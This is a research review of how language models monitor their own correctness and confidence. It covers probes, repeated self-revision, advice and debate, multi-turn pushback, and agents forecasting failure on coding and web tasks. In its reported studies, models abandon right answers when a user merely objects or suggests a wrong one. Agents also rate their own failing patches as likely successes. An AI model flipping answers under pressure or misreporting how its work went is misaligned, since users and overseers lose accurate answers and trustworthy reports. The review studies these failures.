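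More likely, the probe mainly recognises hard problems. Using it to choose the best of 12 attempts at the same problem gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. A probe that could tell right attempts from wrong ones on the same problem with an AUROC of 0.95 should have done far better. Direct comparisons of attempts at the same problem gave mixed results, with clear differences in three models, little difference in a fourth and none in the expected direction in a distilled reasoning model.

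The probe could also predict failure from the first step, before the model had written any error, which would make sense if it were detecting how hard the problem is. A probe that detects difficulty doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong.

In *Once-More*, Gao, Ng and Wang (2026) use uncertainty more cautiously. As a model writes, their system computes the perplexity of each sentence or calculation. Perplexity is another measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities. The system sends passages above a threshold, for example the most uncertain quarter, to a verifier, and the model rewrites only those the verifier rejects. In their tests on Qwen3 models with thinking turned off, wrong answers contained more highly uncertain passages than right ones. This design suits a weak signal because a false alarm usually leads only to an extra check and leaves sound reasoning unchanged.

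### Models that backtrack without being asked

Theron's four models are small, and none of them is a reasoning model. Reasoning models often stop, write that something looks wrong and try again, so the results for ordinary models may not apply to them.

Reasoning models do much better with inserted errors. In Tsui's tests, they fixed errors in their own text almost as often as errors in a user's text, and sometimes slightly more often. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after 4.5% of errors in its own text, compared with 89.4% with thinking on. Adding "Wait" with thinking off raised the figure to 79.3%, so most of the improvement seems to come from getting the model to start checking.

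In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the thinking of four open reasoning models. Qwen3-4B openly corrected 42.7% of them on school problems and 81.9% on competition problems. Three models distilled from DeepSeek R1 openly corrected fewer than 6% on the school problems. Yet in 55% to 78% of cases, their thinking ended with a wrong result and their final answer was still right.

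Phan and colleagues tested whether the models had ignored the faulty thinking and solved the problem again. They hid the question when the model wrote its final answer, and the pattern persisted. They conclude that the models detect errors silently. If so, searching the chain of thought for words such as "wait" would miss many of the corrections.

Recovery was much rarer when the models had made the mistakes themselves. Phan and colleagues report that R1-8B turned wrong thinking into a right answer on 1.9% of school problems, and that every other figure was below 1%. These are percentages of all problems, most of which the models got right from the start. When the thinking ended with a wrong result, the models recovered 0% to 11% of the time, depending on the model and the problems.

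Even this understates how well reasoning models catch their own mistakes. If a model corrects an error before it finishes thinking, its thinking ends with the right result, so the count includes only the mistakes it failed to correct. Finding out how many it caught would require labelling the errors in chains that ended with the right result, which Phan and colleagues avoided because labelling every step was too expensive.

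None of these experiments had a leading commercial model rate its own steps as it reasoned. Tsui's method requires inserting text into a model's reply, which most such models don't allow. Tsui could test a few, and found a blind spot of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Claude Opus 5.5's success as Theron's judge shows that a current model can find most errors in simple mathematics when it reads someone else's work with the correct solution beside it. But only the four small models rated their own steps in Theron's main experiment, so it is unknown how well Opus 5.5 would notice its own errors while writing.

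## What happens to confidence over repeated rounds of revision and challenge?

A language model often has to reconsider an answer, for example when its instructions require it to check its work or when a user or another model disagrees. Reconsidering can lead the model to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one, and it can also change the model's confidence in its final answer.

### When another round of revision helps

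In a much-cited early test, Huang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 school mathematics problems without any new information. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that these totals don't show how many answers GPT-4 corrected and how many it made wrong. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so GPT-4 could have corrected none and made eight right answers wrong, or corrected all nine and made 17 wrong. Huang and colleagues also used the answer key to ensure that GPT-4 revised only wrong answers. The total then rose to 195, so it must have corrected four.

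*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of this early work, found that models could improve their answers when given reliable feedback but struggled to produce that feedback themselves.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, treat repeated revision as a feedback loop that depends on two rates. Let a be the model's accuracy before a round, r the share of wrong answers that the round repairs, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy after the round is:

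a + (1 − a)r − ab

The round helps if the repairs, (1 − a)r, outnumber the breaks, ab. Dividing both by b(1 − a) gives the condition:

r / b > a / (1 − a)

The more accurate a model already is, the harder it is for a round of revision to raise its accuracy. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a round of revision makes 2% of the right answers wrong. That loses 18 right answers, so the round must correct more than 18 of the 100 wrong ones, or 18%, to raise accuracy. With the same 2% loss, it would have to correct just over 3% of the wrong answers at 60% accuracy and more than 98% of them at 98% accuracy.

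Liu and Meng tested seven models on three sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. Revision improved o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, and left o4-mini's unchanged. They report that GPT-5 and four others lost accuracy, though that would make eight models in total, not seven. The models that didn't lose accuracy each changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones.

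Liu and Meng also tried a prompt that told the model to verify its answer first. This cut the share of right answers that GPT-4o-mini changed to wrong ones from 2% to zero, and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. Changing 2% of right answers can lower accuracy by at most two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. They suspect that getting the model to correct more of its wrong answers would require different training.

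The 0.5% boundary can't be a general rule, because whether revision raises accuracy also depends on the model's initial accuracy and its repair rate. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) tested Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises its answer and then rewrites it, on 680 attempts at mathematics problems by four models. Self-Refine made 4.5% of right answers wrong and corrected 17.3% of wrong ones. Only 42% of the answers were right at first, so accuracy rose by 8.1 points. At the same two rates, a model that started at 90% would lose about 2.3 points. It might lose more in practice, since a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to correct. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, corrected only 10% of its errors with Self-Refine.

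*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) found the same effect of starting accuracy across 29 open models. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% accuracy on school mathematics problems. Revision made 19.1% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Revision made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong and corrected 35% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell because it needed to correct about 46% to break even.

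Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Zhang also tried five wordings of the revision request on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it the least.

### Repeating the loop

If the two rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards a fixed level. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a formula for this. In the notation used above, accuracy after t rounds is:

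L − (1 − b − r)^t × (L − a), where L = r / (r + b)

If a model corrects 10% of its wrong answers and changes 2% of its right ones to wrong in each round, its accuracy approaches 10 / 12, or 83%, wherever it starts. After five rounds, a model that starts at 60% reaches 71%, and one that starts at 90% falls to 87%. More rounds therefore can't help a model that is already above 83%.

The rates don't always stay the same. Samanta and colleagues let models leave the loop once they judged their answer right. In later rounds, the models became less and less able to recognise the right answers still in the loop. This is partly expected, because the only right answers left were ones the model had already rejected at least once. Even so, the loop corrected more answers than it made wrong.

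Models that repeatedly revise their own work can also end up rewording it without changing its content. *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding* (DeVilling, 2025) calls this the Mirror Loop. In the study, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash tried to improve their own previous output over ten rounds, on tasks that included arithmetic, code and explanations. The amount of text that changed per round fell by 55% between the early and late rounds, and wrong answers often remained in tidier form. After a single outside check in the third round, such as running the code or looking up a fact, the amount of change rose again by 28%.

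This was a small experiment with 144 sequences, an average of six for each combination of model, task type and condition. Its main measure, edit distance, counts changes in wording, so it can't directly show whether the content changed. A model with nothing left to fix would also make fewer edits. The stronger evidence is that correctness did not rise, although DeVilling's summary gives no figures for this.

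When a model keeps the same answer for ten rounds, the later rounds add little if each one only rewords the last, even though the model may appear to have confirmed the answer ten times. Answers can keep improving when the revision process includes a real test. *ExeCRE* (2026) estimates a program's reliability by running it, and with this method GPT-5.2 was still improving its code in later rounds.

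### Advice from another model

Bayesian updating determines how much a model should change its confidence after outside advice, assuming the adviser's errors are independent of the model's. Suppose a model is 75% sure of one of two options, which is odds of 3 to 1, and is then told that an adviser who is right 70% of the time chose the same option. The adviser's odds of being right are 7 to 3, and multiplying the two odds gives 7 to 1, or 87.5%. If the adviser chose the other option, the model should divide its odds by the adviser's instead, which gives 9 to 7, or about 56%. The model should then keep its answer but be much less sure of it.

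Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with this ideal in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. A model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then either saw no advice or read that another model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%, had chosen the same option or the opposite one. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could combine any advice with any question. They also varied whether the model could see its first answer. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two options.

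Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer. With the answer visible, it changed only when the advice opposed that answer. Some of the changes with the answer hidden were random, because the model had to choose again from scratch. But seeing the answer also made the model more confident in it. This added confidence is hard to justify, because the model had answered without written reasoning, so seeing its choice gave it no new information about the city.

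The models also gave opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice. The prompt stated how accurate the adviser was, so both kinds should have shifted the odds equally. In ordinary conversation, giving more weight to opposing advice might be reasonable, because a user who bothers to object may well know something.

The researchers found both effects in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Together, the effects could explain why the same model can seem to resist changing its answer but give it up easily when someone disagrees. Its confidence can rise because it sees its own answer, or fall too far because someone objects, and neither change necessarily reflects the strength of the evidence.

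### Debates in which both sides expect to win

A debate can reveal overconfidence even if we don't know which side is right. If exactly one side can win, the two sides' chances must add up to 100%, so their average confidence should be 50%.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates between pairs of ten models on six policy questions. Each model privately stated its chance of winning after each of its speeches. In other versions of the experiment, models debated copies of themselves.

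| Debate | First round | Second round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Average confidence rose in all three versions, although it should have stayed at 50%. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with at least 75% confidence. If a model had good reason to grow more confident because its opponent argued badly, the opponent should have grown less confident by the same amount.

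The timing of the question may have contributed, because a model stated its confidence just after writing its own speech and before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round. Its own best arguments were therefore the most recent ones it had seen. A well-calibrated debater would still allow for an equally good reply that it hadn't yet read.

It is less clear how much these figures apply to self-monitoring in general, because the experiment assigned each model a side and had it argue as persuasively as possible. That could encourage a model to sound like a confident advocate even in private. People do something similar. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters whose confidence averaged 65%, though it varied much more from person to person. The debates are good evidence that models' confidence can rise without justification when they argue for a position, but weaker evidence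 about models that are trying to find the right answer.

### When useful facts arrive

As a conversation supplies more facts, a model's best guess becomes more likely to be right on average, so its confidence in that guess should rise too. A forecast of whether the model will eventually succeed is different, because it should already account for the facts still to come.

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with guessing games and quiz questions. In one game, the model had to identify a city from clues given one at a time, such as its continent, its climate and whether it was on the coast. The model guessed at every turn, and the researchers used several methods to measure its confidence in that guess.

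They used two measures of quality. The first, InfoECE, groups turns by how far the conversation has progressed, then averages the gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy. The second, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of turns in a conversation. It takes the number of pairs in which confidence was higher at the later turn, subtracts the number in which it was lower, and divides by the total number of pairs. If confidence goes from 30% to 50%, 40% and then 70%, it rises in five of the six pairs and falls in one, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

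For most models and datasets, stated confidence and P(True), the probability a model gives to its answer being true, had an InfoECE between 40 and 80 points. The researchers proposed using P(Sufficient) instead, the probability a model gives to the clues so far being enough to show that the answer is the only correct one. A model that correctly guesses "Paris" from the clue "a European capital" should give this a low probability, because many other cities still fit. With Llama-3.1-70B on the city game, P(Sufficient) had an InfoECE of 5.3 and a τ of 0.82, while P(True) had an InfoECE of 80.0 and a τ of 0.03.

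A low InfoECE, like a low ordinary ECE, doesn't show that a signal distinguishes right guesses from wrong ones. A high τ doesn't show this either, since a signal that only counted turns would get 1.0.

To test whether confidence simply tracked the number of turns, the researchers replaced some clues with empty exchanges in which the model learned nothing about the city. Confidence should stay the same after these. Qwen2.5-72B's P(True) rose by 14.6 points, about half as much as after a real clue. Llama-3.1-70B's P(Sufficient) fell from 14% to 3% after an empty exchange and rose to 28% after a real clue. The researchers count this fall in the method's favour, but it is also an error, because the earlier clues still supported the guess just as well. Qwen2.5-72B's P(Sufficient) fell by nearly the same amount in both cases, about 12 points after an empty exchange and 13 after a real clue.

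The format of the clues also affected confidence. When the researchers put the same clues into a single summary, accuracy hardly changed, but Qwen2.5-7B's average P(Sufficient) on a version of the game twenty questions dropped from 63% to 13%. A confidence threshold for deciding when a model knows enough to answer would therefore have to change with the layout of the conversation.

### When a user pushes back without evidence

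A bare "I think that's wrong" contains little information, so it should change a model's confidence only slightly. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated this kind of pressure from the answer that a user may suggest along with it. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and then received one of several follow-up messages:

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers broken (of 119) |
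|---|---|---|
| Asks again, and says to change only if sure of a mistake | 0 | 5 |
| Asks again with "Again, briefly" | 4 | 12 |
| Says the answer is wrong, without suggesting another | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

When the user said only that the answer was wrong, the model changed 60% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 15% of its wrong ones, which cut accuracy from about 60% to 30%. When the user stated an answer, it had a large effect whether it was right or wrong. The model was apparently responding to what the user said and hardly checking whether it was true. Tran found that stating the correct answer had the same strong effect on several other small models.

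Of the 81 errors that survived one repetition of the question, asking again up to the fifth turn fixed two, and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording. Tran also gave the model one sentence from a retrieved document. This fixed 67% to 76% of such errors, depending on the model, if the sentence contained the answer and 2% to 12% if it didn't. So repetition is poor evidence that a model's answer is right.

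Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured how persuasive messages affect calibration. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each turn, which they call ECE@T. On trivia questions, the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's token-probability confidence rose from 6.4% in the first turn to 26.4% in the second. It also rose by more than ten points on two other question sets. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

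As a remedy, they trained a small network, MTCal, to estimate confidence from the model's activations. For each turn, they sorted past answers into groups by token-probability confidence and trained MTCal to predict each group's accuracy. On the trivia questions, this reduced second-turn ECE from 26.4% to 2.3%. The Brier score, which also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved only from 0.222 to 0.200 over all turns. This suggests MTCal mainly corrects the overall level of confidence after a challenge and adds less information about which answers are wrong.

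They also proposed ConfChat, which uses MTCal's estimates while the model writes its reply. At each step, it combines each candidate token's probability with the estimated confidence and also considers candidates from the first turn. This makes it harder for a persuasive message to displace a well-supported first answer. ConfChat improved accuracy in their tests, but it requires access to the model's activations and extra computation at every token.

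### Different confidence signals come apart

Studies of confidence in conversation often choose one signal and treat it as the model's confidence. Tran measured four signals in the same conversations, before and after a user challenged Qwen2.5-7B and suggested a wrong answer:

| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
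| Token-probability confidence | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Judged by ECE alone, the challenge appeared to improve the model's calibration, harm it or leave it almost unchanged, depending on the confidence signal. The improvement for stated confidence is misleading, because average stated confidence was about 30 points below accuracy both before and after the challenge. This model was underconfident, unlike most models in other studies.

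P(True) held up best here, which fits with its use of a separate question about whether the answer is true. The probe did worse partly because its score rose on wrong answers that the model kept. Tran had trained it to recognise right answers in the first turn, but in the second it tracked whether the model would keep its answer more than whether the answer was true. That result replicated on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for four other models. The disagreement between signals was more general, though its pattern varied by model. Tran had planned in advance to test two other hypotheses about the signals, and the data supported neither. The findings reported here came from exploring the data, so they need confirmation.

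### Can a correctness signal filter out harmful revisions?

Revision can repair some answers and break others. Hu (2026) argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that keeping the good changes while blocking the harmful ones is no easier than knowing which first answers were right. A change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so filtering out harmful changes requires judging whether that answer was correct.

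Hu tested this by telling models how a panel of peers had answered a multiple-choice question. The panel always disagreed with the model and gave no arguments. The best available signals predicted whether the model's first answer was right with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89, averaging about 0.72. Filters for harmful changes of answer generally did no better. Neither combining signals nor drawing more samples helped. A classifier applied to the model's written reasons for changing its answer had an AUROC of 0.46, about the same as guessing.

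Hu also steered the models' activations along a direction associated with correctness. This changed how often they revised their answers, but within the useful range, harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together.

The equivalence is exact for harmful changes but less exact for beneficial ones, because Hu counts any move away from a wrong answer as beneficial, even if the model moves to another wrong answer. The argument also doesn't set a fixed limit on how good a filter can be. A filter could do better than the ones Hu tested if the model judged its answers better or if the filter had access to new evidence.

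An imperfect filter can still raise accuracy. In 1,000 answers, the model that starts at 90% accuracy, repairs 10% of its wrong answers and breaks 2% of its right ones would repair 10 and break 18, a net loss of eight. A filter with an AUROC of 0.72 might let through half of the repairs and a fifth of the breaks. That would leave 5 repairs and 3.6 breaks, a net gain of 1.4. Hu accepts that whether a filter raises accuracy depends on the ratio of harmful to beneficial changes.

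Zhang's study of 29 models tested filters that use signals from the first answer to decide whether to revise it. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when a filter chose which answers to revise. On the causal reasoning test, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using its filter left accuracy at 56.1%. Zhang describes the results as exploratory because the records don't show that every filter was tested on new questions.

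Such filters fail partly because a model can detect an error without being able to correct it, so revising a flagged wrong answer may not help. Filters also flag right answers. If a filter flags three right answers for every wrong one, which can easily happen when the model is usually right, revision raises accuracy only if it fixes the flagged wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it breaks the flagged right ones.

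In groups of models, the same weakness can entrench an error. Hu let models see one another's answers over repeated rounds. The final consensus was right at least 71% of the time when most of the group started out right, but at most 36% of the time when most started out wrong. Increasing the group from six to 24 models didn't help. Hu estimates that a filter would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to prevent these collapses. Not showing a model a unanimous panel helped more, since unanimous wrong panels caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as mixed ones.

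### How to interpret a rise or fall over rounds

A rise in confidence is good evidence of progress only if confidence would not have risen in the same round without new information. The empty exchanges in the guessing games test this. If confidence rises by 15 points after a real clue and by 14 after an empty one, nearly all of the rise could come from the conversation getting longer. A debate allows a similar check, because both sides can't become more likely to win at the same time.

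A fall in stated confidence is just as ambiguous. In Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence dropped by an average of 15 points after a user challenged its answer and supplied the correct one, even though its accuracy rose to 84.5%. Anyone who used that drop as a signal to stop the conversation would have stopped it just as the answers improved. Before using such a signal, developers would need to measure how it changes after useful, empty and misleading messages, and compare those changes with changes in accuracy. They would also need to do this for each model, since Tran found that Phi-4's stated confidence rose after the same messages.

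## Can an agent tell during a long task that it is going to fail?

An agent that works for hours on a program or a research question sees far more evidence of its progress than a model answering a single question. Tests pass or fail, commands return errors, and searches find something useful or nothing. If the agent could use this evidence to forecast failure, a person could step in before it wasted more time or did damage. Three studies have tested such forecasts. Their results differ on whether confidence rises or falls during the work and whether the final estimate is useful.

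### Falling confidence that carries little information

Kaddour and colleagues gave GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks that usually require changes to several files. A second instance of the same model estimated the chance of success at each stage. The table shows the mean estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
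|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Finished patch, told to look for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

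Models that reviewed finished patches predicted success rates of 61% to 77%, but only 22% to 35% of the patches worked. The models were also little better than chance at ranking good patches above bad ones. Their mistakes were mostly optimistic. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success, while 11% of the estimates for successful tasks gave less than a 30% chance.

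Claude's confidence fell as it worked, but the decline gave little indication of which tasks would fail. Its mean estimate dropped from 58% to 17%, while AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Confidence fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and by 38 on tasks that failed. That difference is small and could be chance, but a useful early warning would require a larger drop on the tasks that failed. The overconfidence gap alone could be misleading here, because it shrank from 31 points to 10 by the halfway mark, which could be mistaken for a sign that Claude was learning how the task was going.

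Claude's estimate then rose from 17% to 61% once there was a finished patch to review. The average chance of success over the same 100 tasks can't have changed that much in the last quarter of the work. More likely, Claude gave a higher estimate because a tidy patch looks better than a record of half-finished edits.

For all three models, forecasts made before the agent started work ranked the tasks slightly better than reviews of the finished patch did. The differences are well within the margin of error (for Claude's 0.64, the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78), so seeing the patch didn't clearly help. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster gave the agent a 45% chance of success because the exact name of the setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. A reviewer who saw the finished patch found it plausible and gave it an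 82% chance, but the patch failed.

### Does a bug-finding prompt add information?

Kaddour and colleagues also told some reviewers to search for bugs before giving an estimate. One patch, which failed, was meant to make a library website return an extra identifier. The standard reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

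This prompt gave the best calibration of all the methods for reviewing patches, cutting ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. But when reviewers are this overconfident, anything that lowers every estimate will improve calibration, whether or not it finds a single bug. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked whether the prompt lowered estimates more for the patches that failed:

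| | Average drop on successes | Average drop on failures | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt only lowered every confidence estimate. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01 without any search for bugs. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt seems to have added some useful information, but with only 22 and 27 successes to compare, neither result is statistically significant.

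Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before starting a task, all three models agreed on whether they would succeed 87% of the time, but only 13% of those predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. Always predicting failure would have been right on 65% to 78% of the tasks, depending on the model.

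### Rising confidence, and agents that bet on themselves

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested ten OpenAI and Claude models, counting different reasoning settings separately, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after every call it estimated its own chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the agents that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

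All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value, because their confidence climbed faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, but confidence in the failing runs later caught up. For these models, an estimate from early in the run therefore predicted success better than one from just before submission.

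Most of the OpenAI models improved at ranking as they worked, but across all ten models, only four had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after their first tool call. Several Sonnet models recovered some of their lost discrimination when asked to reflect on their work after submitting it. Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning models to do better, since reasoning training might encourage agents to notice and correct mistakes, but the reasoning models did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

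In a separate experiment, models estimated how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. The researchers turned reasoning off because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning before forecasting. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could rank the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

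Barkan and colleagues then added a penalty for failure by offering models nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a working Python function and charging $1 for a faulty one. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept, and it received the result if it did. The model could fulfil half the contracts, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, the same as declining all of them. Accepting only the ones it could fulfil would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

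By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose, although it hadn't become better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Being selective is profitable even when a model is mediocre at ranking tasks by its chance of success. If each success earns $1 and each failure loses $1, a model that accepts half the contracts and succeeds at 65% of those earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per contract offered.

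The models' decisions were broadly rational given their stated chances of success, which suggests that their errors came more from poor monitoring than from poor control. Even after nine contracts, every model's average estimate was still above 50%. Sonnet's greater caution is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because the models had been told in the prompt that a past failure meant they were overconfident and should be more selective.

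### A good signal that arrives late

Results are far better for agents that search the web. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to one trillion parameters. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, BrowseComp (which asks for facts that are hard to find online) and BrowseComp's Chinese counterpart. Each agent could make up to 80 searches and page visits, attempted every question eight times, and gave a confidence figure at every step.

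Confidence at the final step separated right answers from wrong ones with a mean AUROC of 0.85. It mostly beat methods that compared the answers from all eight attempts, which need eight times the computation. Halfway through the run, however, no signal based on stated confidence or token probabilities had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Training classifiers on several signals at once didn't improve the early forecasts.

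The final estimates were still badly calibrated, averaging 65% with an expected calibration error of 0.34. Halfway through, confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of those runs succeeded.

Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It tried headmasters who became ambassadors, then headmasters with a Nobel-winning pupil, then all the clues together. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over these searches, but the last one led to the right man. The early figures were little help in predicting how the run would end because they applied to searches the agent soon abandoned.

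The researchers counted how often agents switched approach by searching the transcripts for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch, but was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The same pattern held when they grouped one model's BrowseComp questions by difficulty. AUROC in the three groups was between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last switch, and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps later.

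This is reasonable evidence that early confidence is a poor predictor of the outcome, but weaker evidence that switching is the cause, because an agent that has made its last change of direction is also closer to the end and has probably found more of the answer. Switching also doesn't explain some differences between tasks. Only 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam contained a detected switch, yet Li and colleagues report that signals at the halfway point were weak there too.

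The wording of the question may matter just as much. In the main experiment, the prompt asked how likely the next search or page visit was to produce useful information. An agent can correctly expect its next search to be useless and still find the answer later. Two alternative prompts, tried on one model, asked whether continuing along the current path would lead to the right answer, and confidence was again weak until late in the run. But an agent that plans to change course should also answer "probably not" to that question, even if it expects to succeed in the end. Barkan and colleagues asked whether the agent would eventually succeed, which is closer to what an early warning needs to measure.

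### Restarting after completion or intervening midway

Li and colleagues also compared two existing ways of acting on low confidence, using two models and all three sets of questions. With AUQ, the agent pauses to reflect and replan whenever its confidence in a step falls below 80%. With BrowseConf-Neg, the agent always finishes its attempt, then starts again from scratch if its final confidence is below 90%, for up to ten attempts in all. Each time it restarts, it is told that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting after completion was more accurate in every case.

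This is partly because low confidence halfway through a run barely predicted failure. Of the runs with confidence below 80% at that point, 68% went on to fail, compared with about 62% of all runs. At the end, 95% of the runs below 80% had failed, but this threshold flagged only 46% of the failures. A 90% threshold flagged 76% of them, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed. Interrupting a run may also disrupt an agent that was about to change direction anyway.

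But the two methods differ in more than their timing. A restart gives the agent a complete new attempt without its earlier notes and mistakes, while reflection keeps them in view. Some of the benefit may come from trying again, and a comparison with restarts triggered at random would show how much the confidence signal contributes.

Restarting also suits web research because searches don't change anything. A coding agent may have changed files or a database, and someone would have to undo those changes first. The confidence level at which a restart is worthwhile also depends on the resources another attempt would use.

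### Why the studies disagree

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues ran three of their models on TerminalBench 2.0 as well, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence on both kinds of work:

| | Research, halfway | Research, end | Command line, halfway | Command line, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
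| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Halfway confidence was more informative on the command-line tasks. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change the system the agent is working on, so an early mistake is harder to recover from. If they are right, Kaddour and colleagues' results are more puzzling, since their agents also wrote code and their halfway AUROCs were only 0.51 to 0.64.

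The forecast may also depend on who makes it. Claude models grew more confident when they rated their own work in progress, but a second instance of Claude grew less confident when it read the record of another agent's work. An agent in the middle of a task has just written the reasons for its latest step, and those reasons may make it more confident. This would fit Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma became more confident in an answer when it could see that the answer was its own. But the two agent studies used different Claude models and tasks, and neither had both kinds of forecaster judge the same runs.

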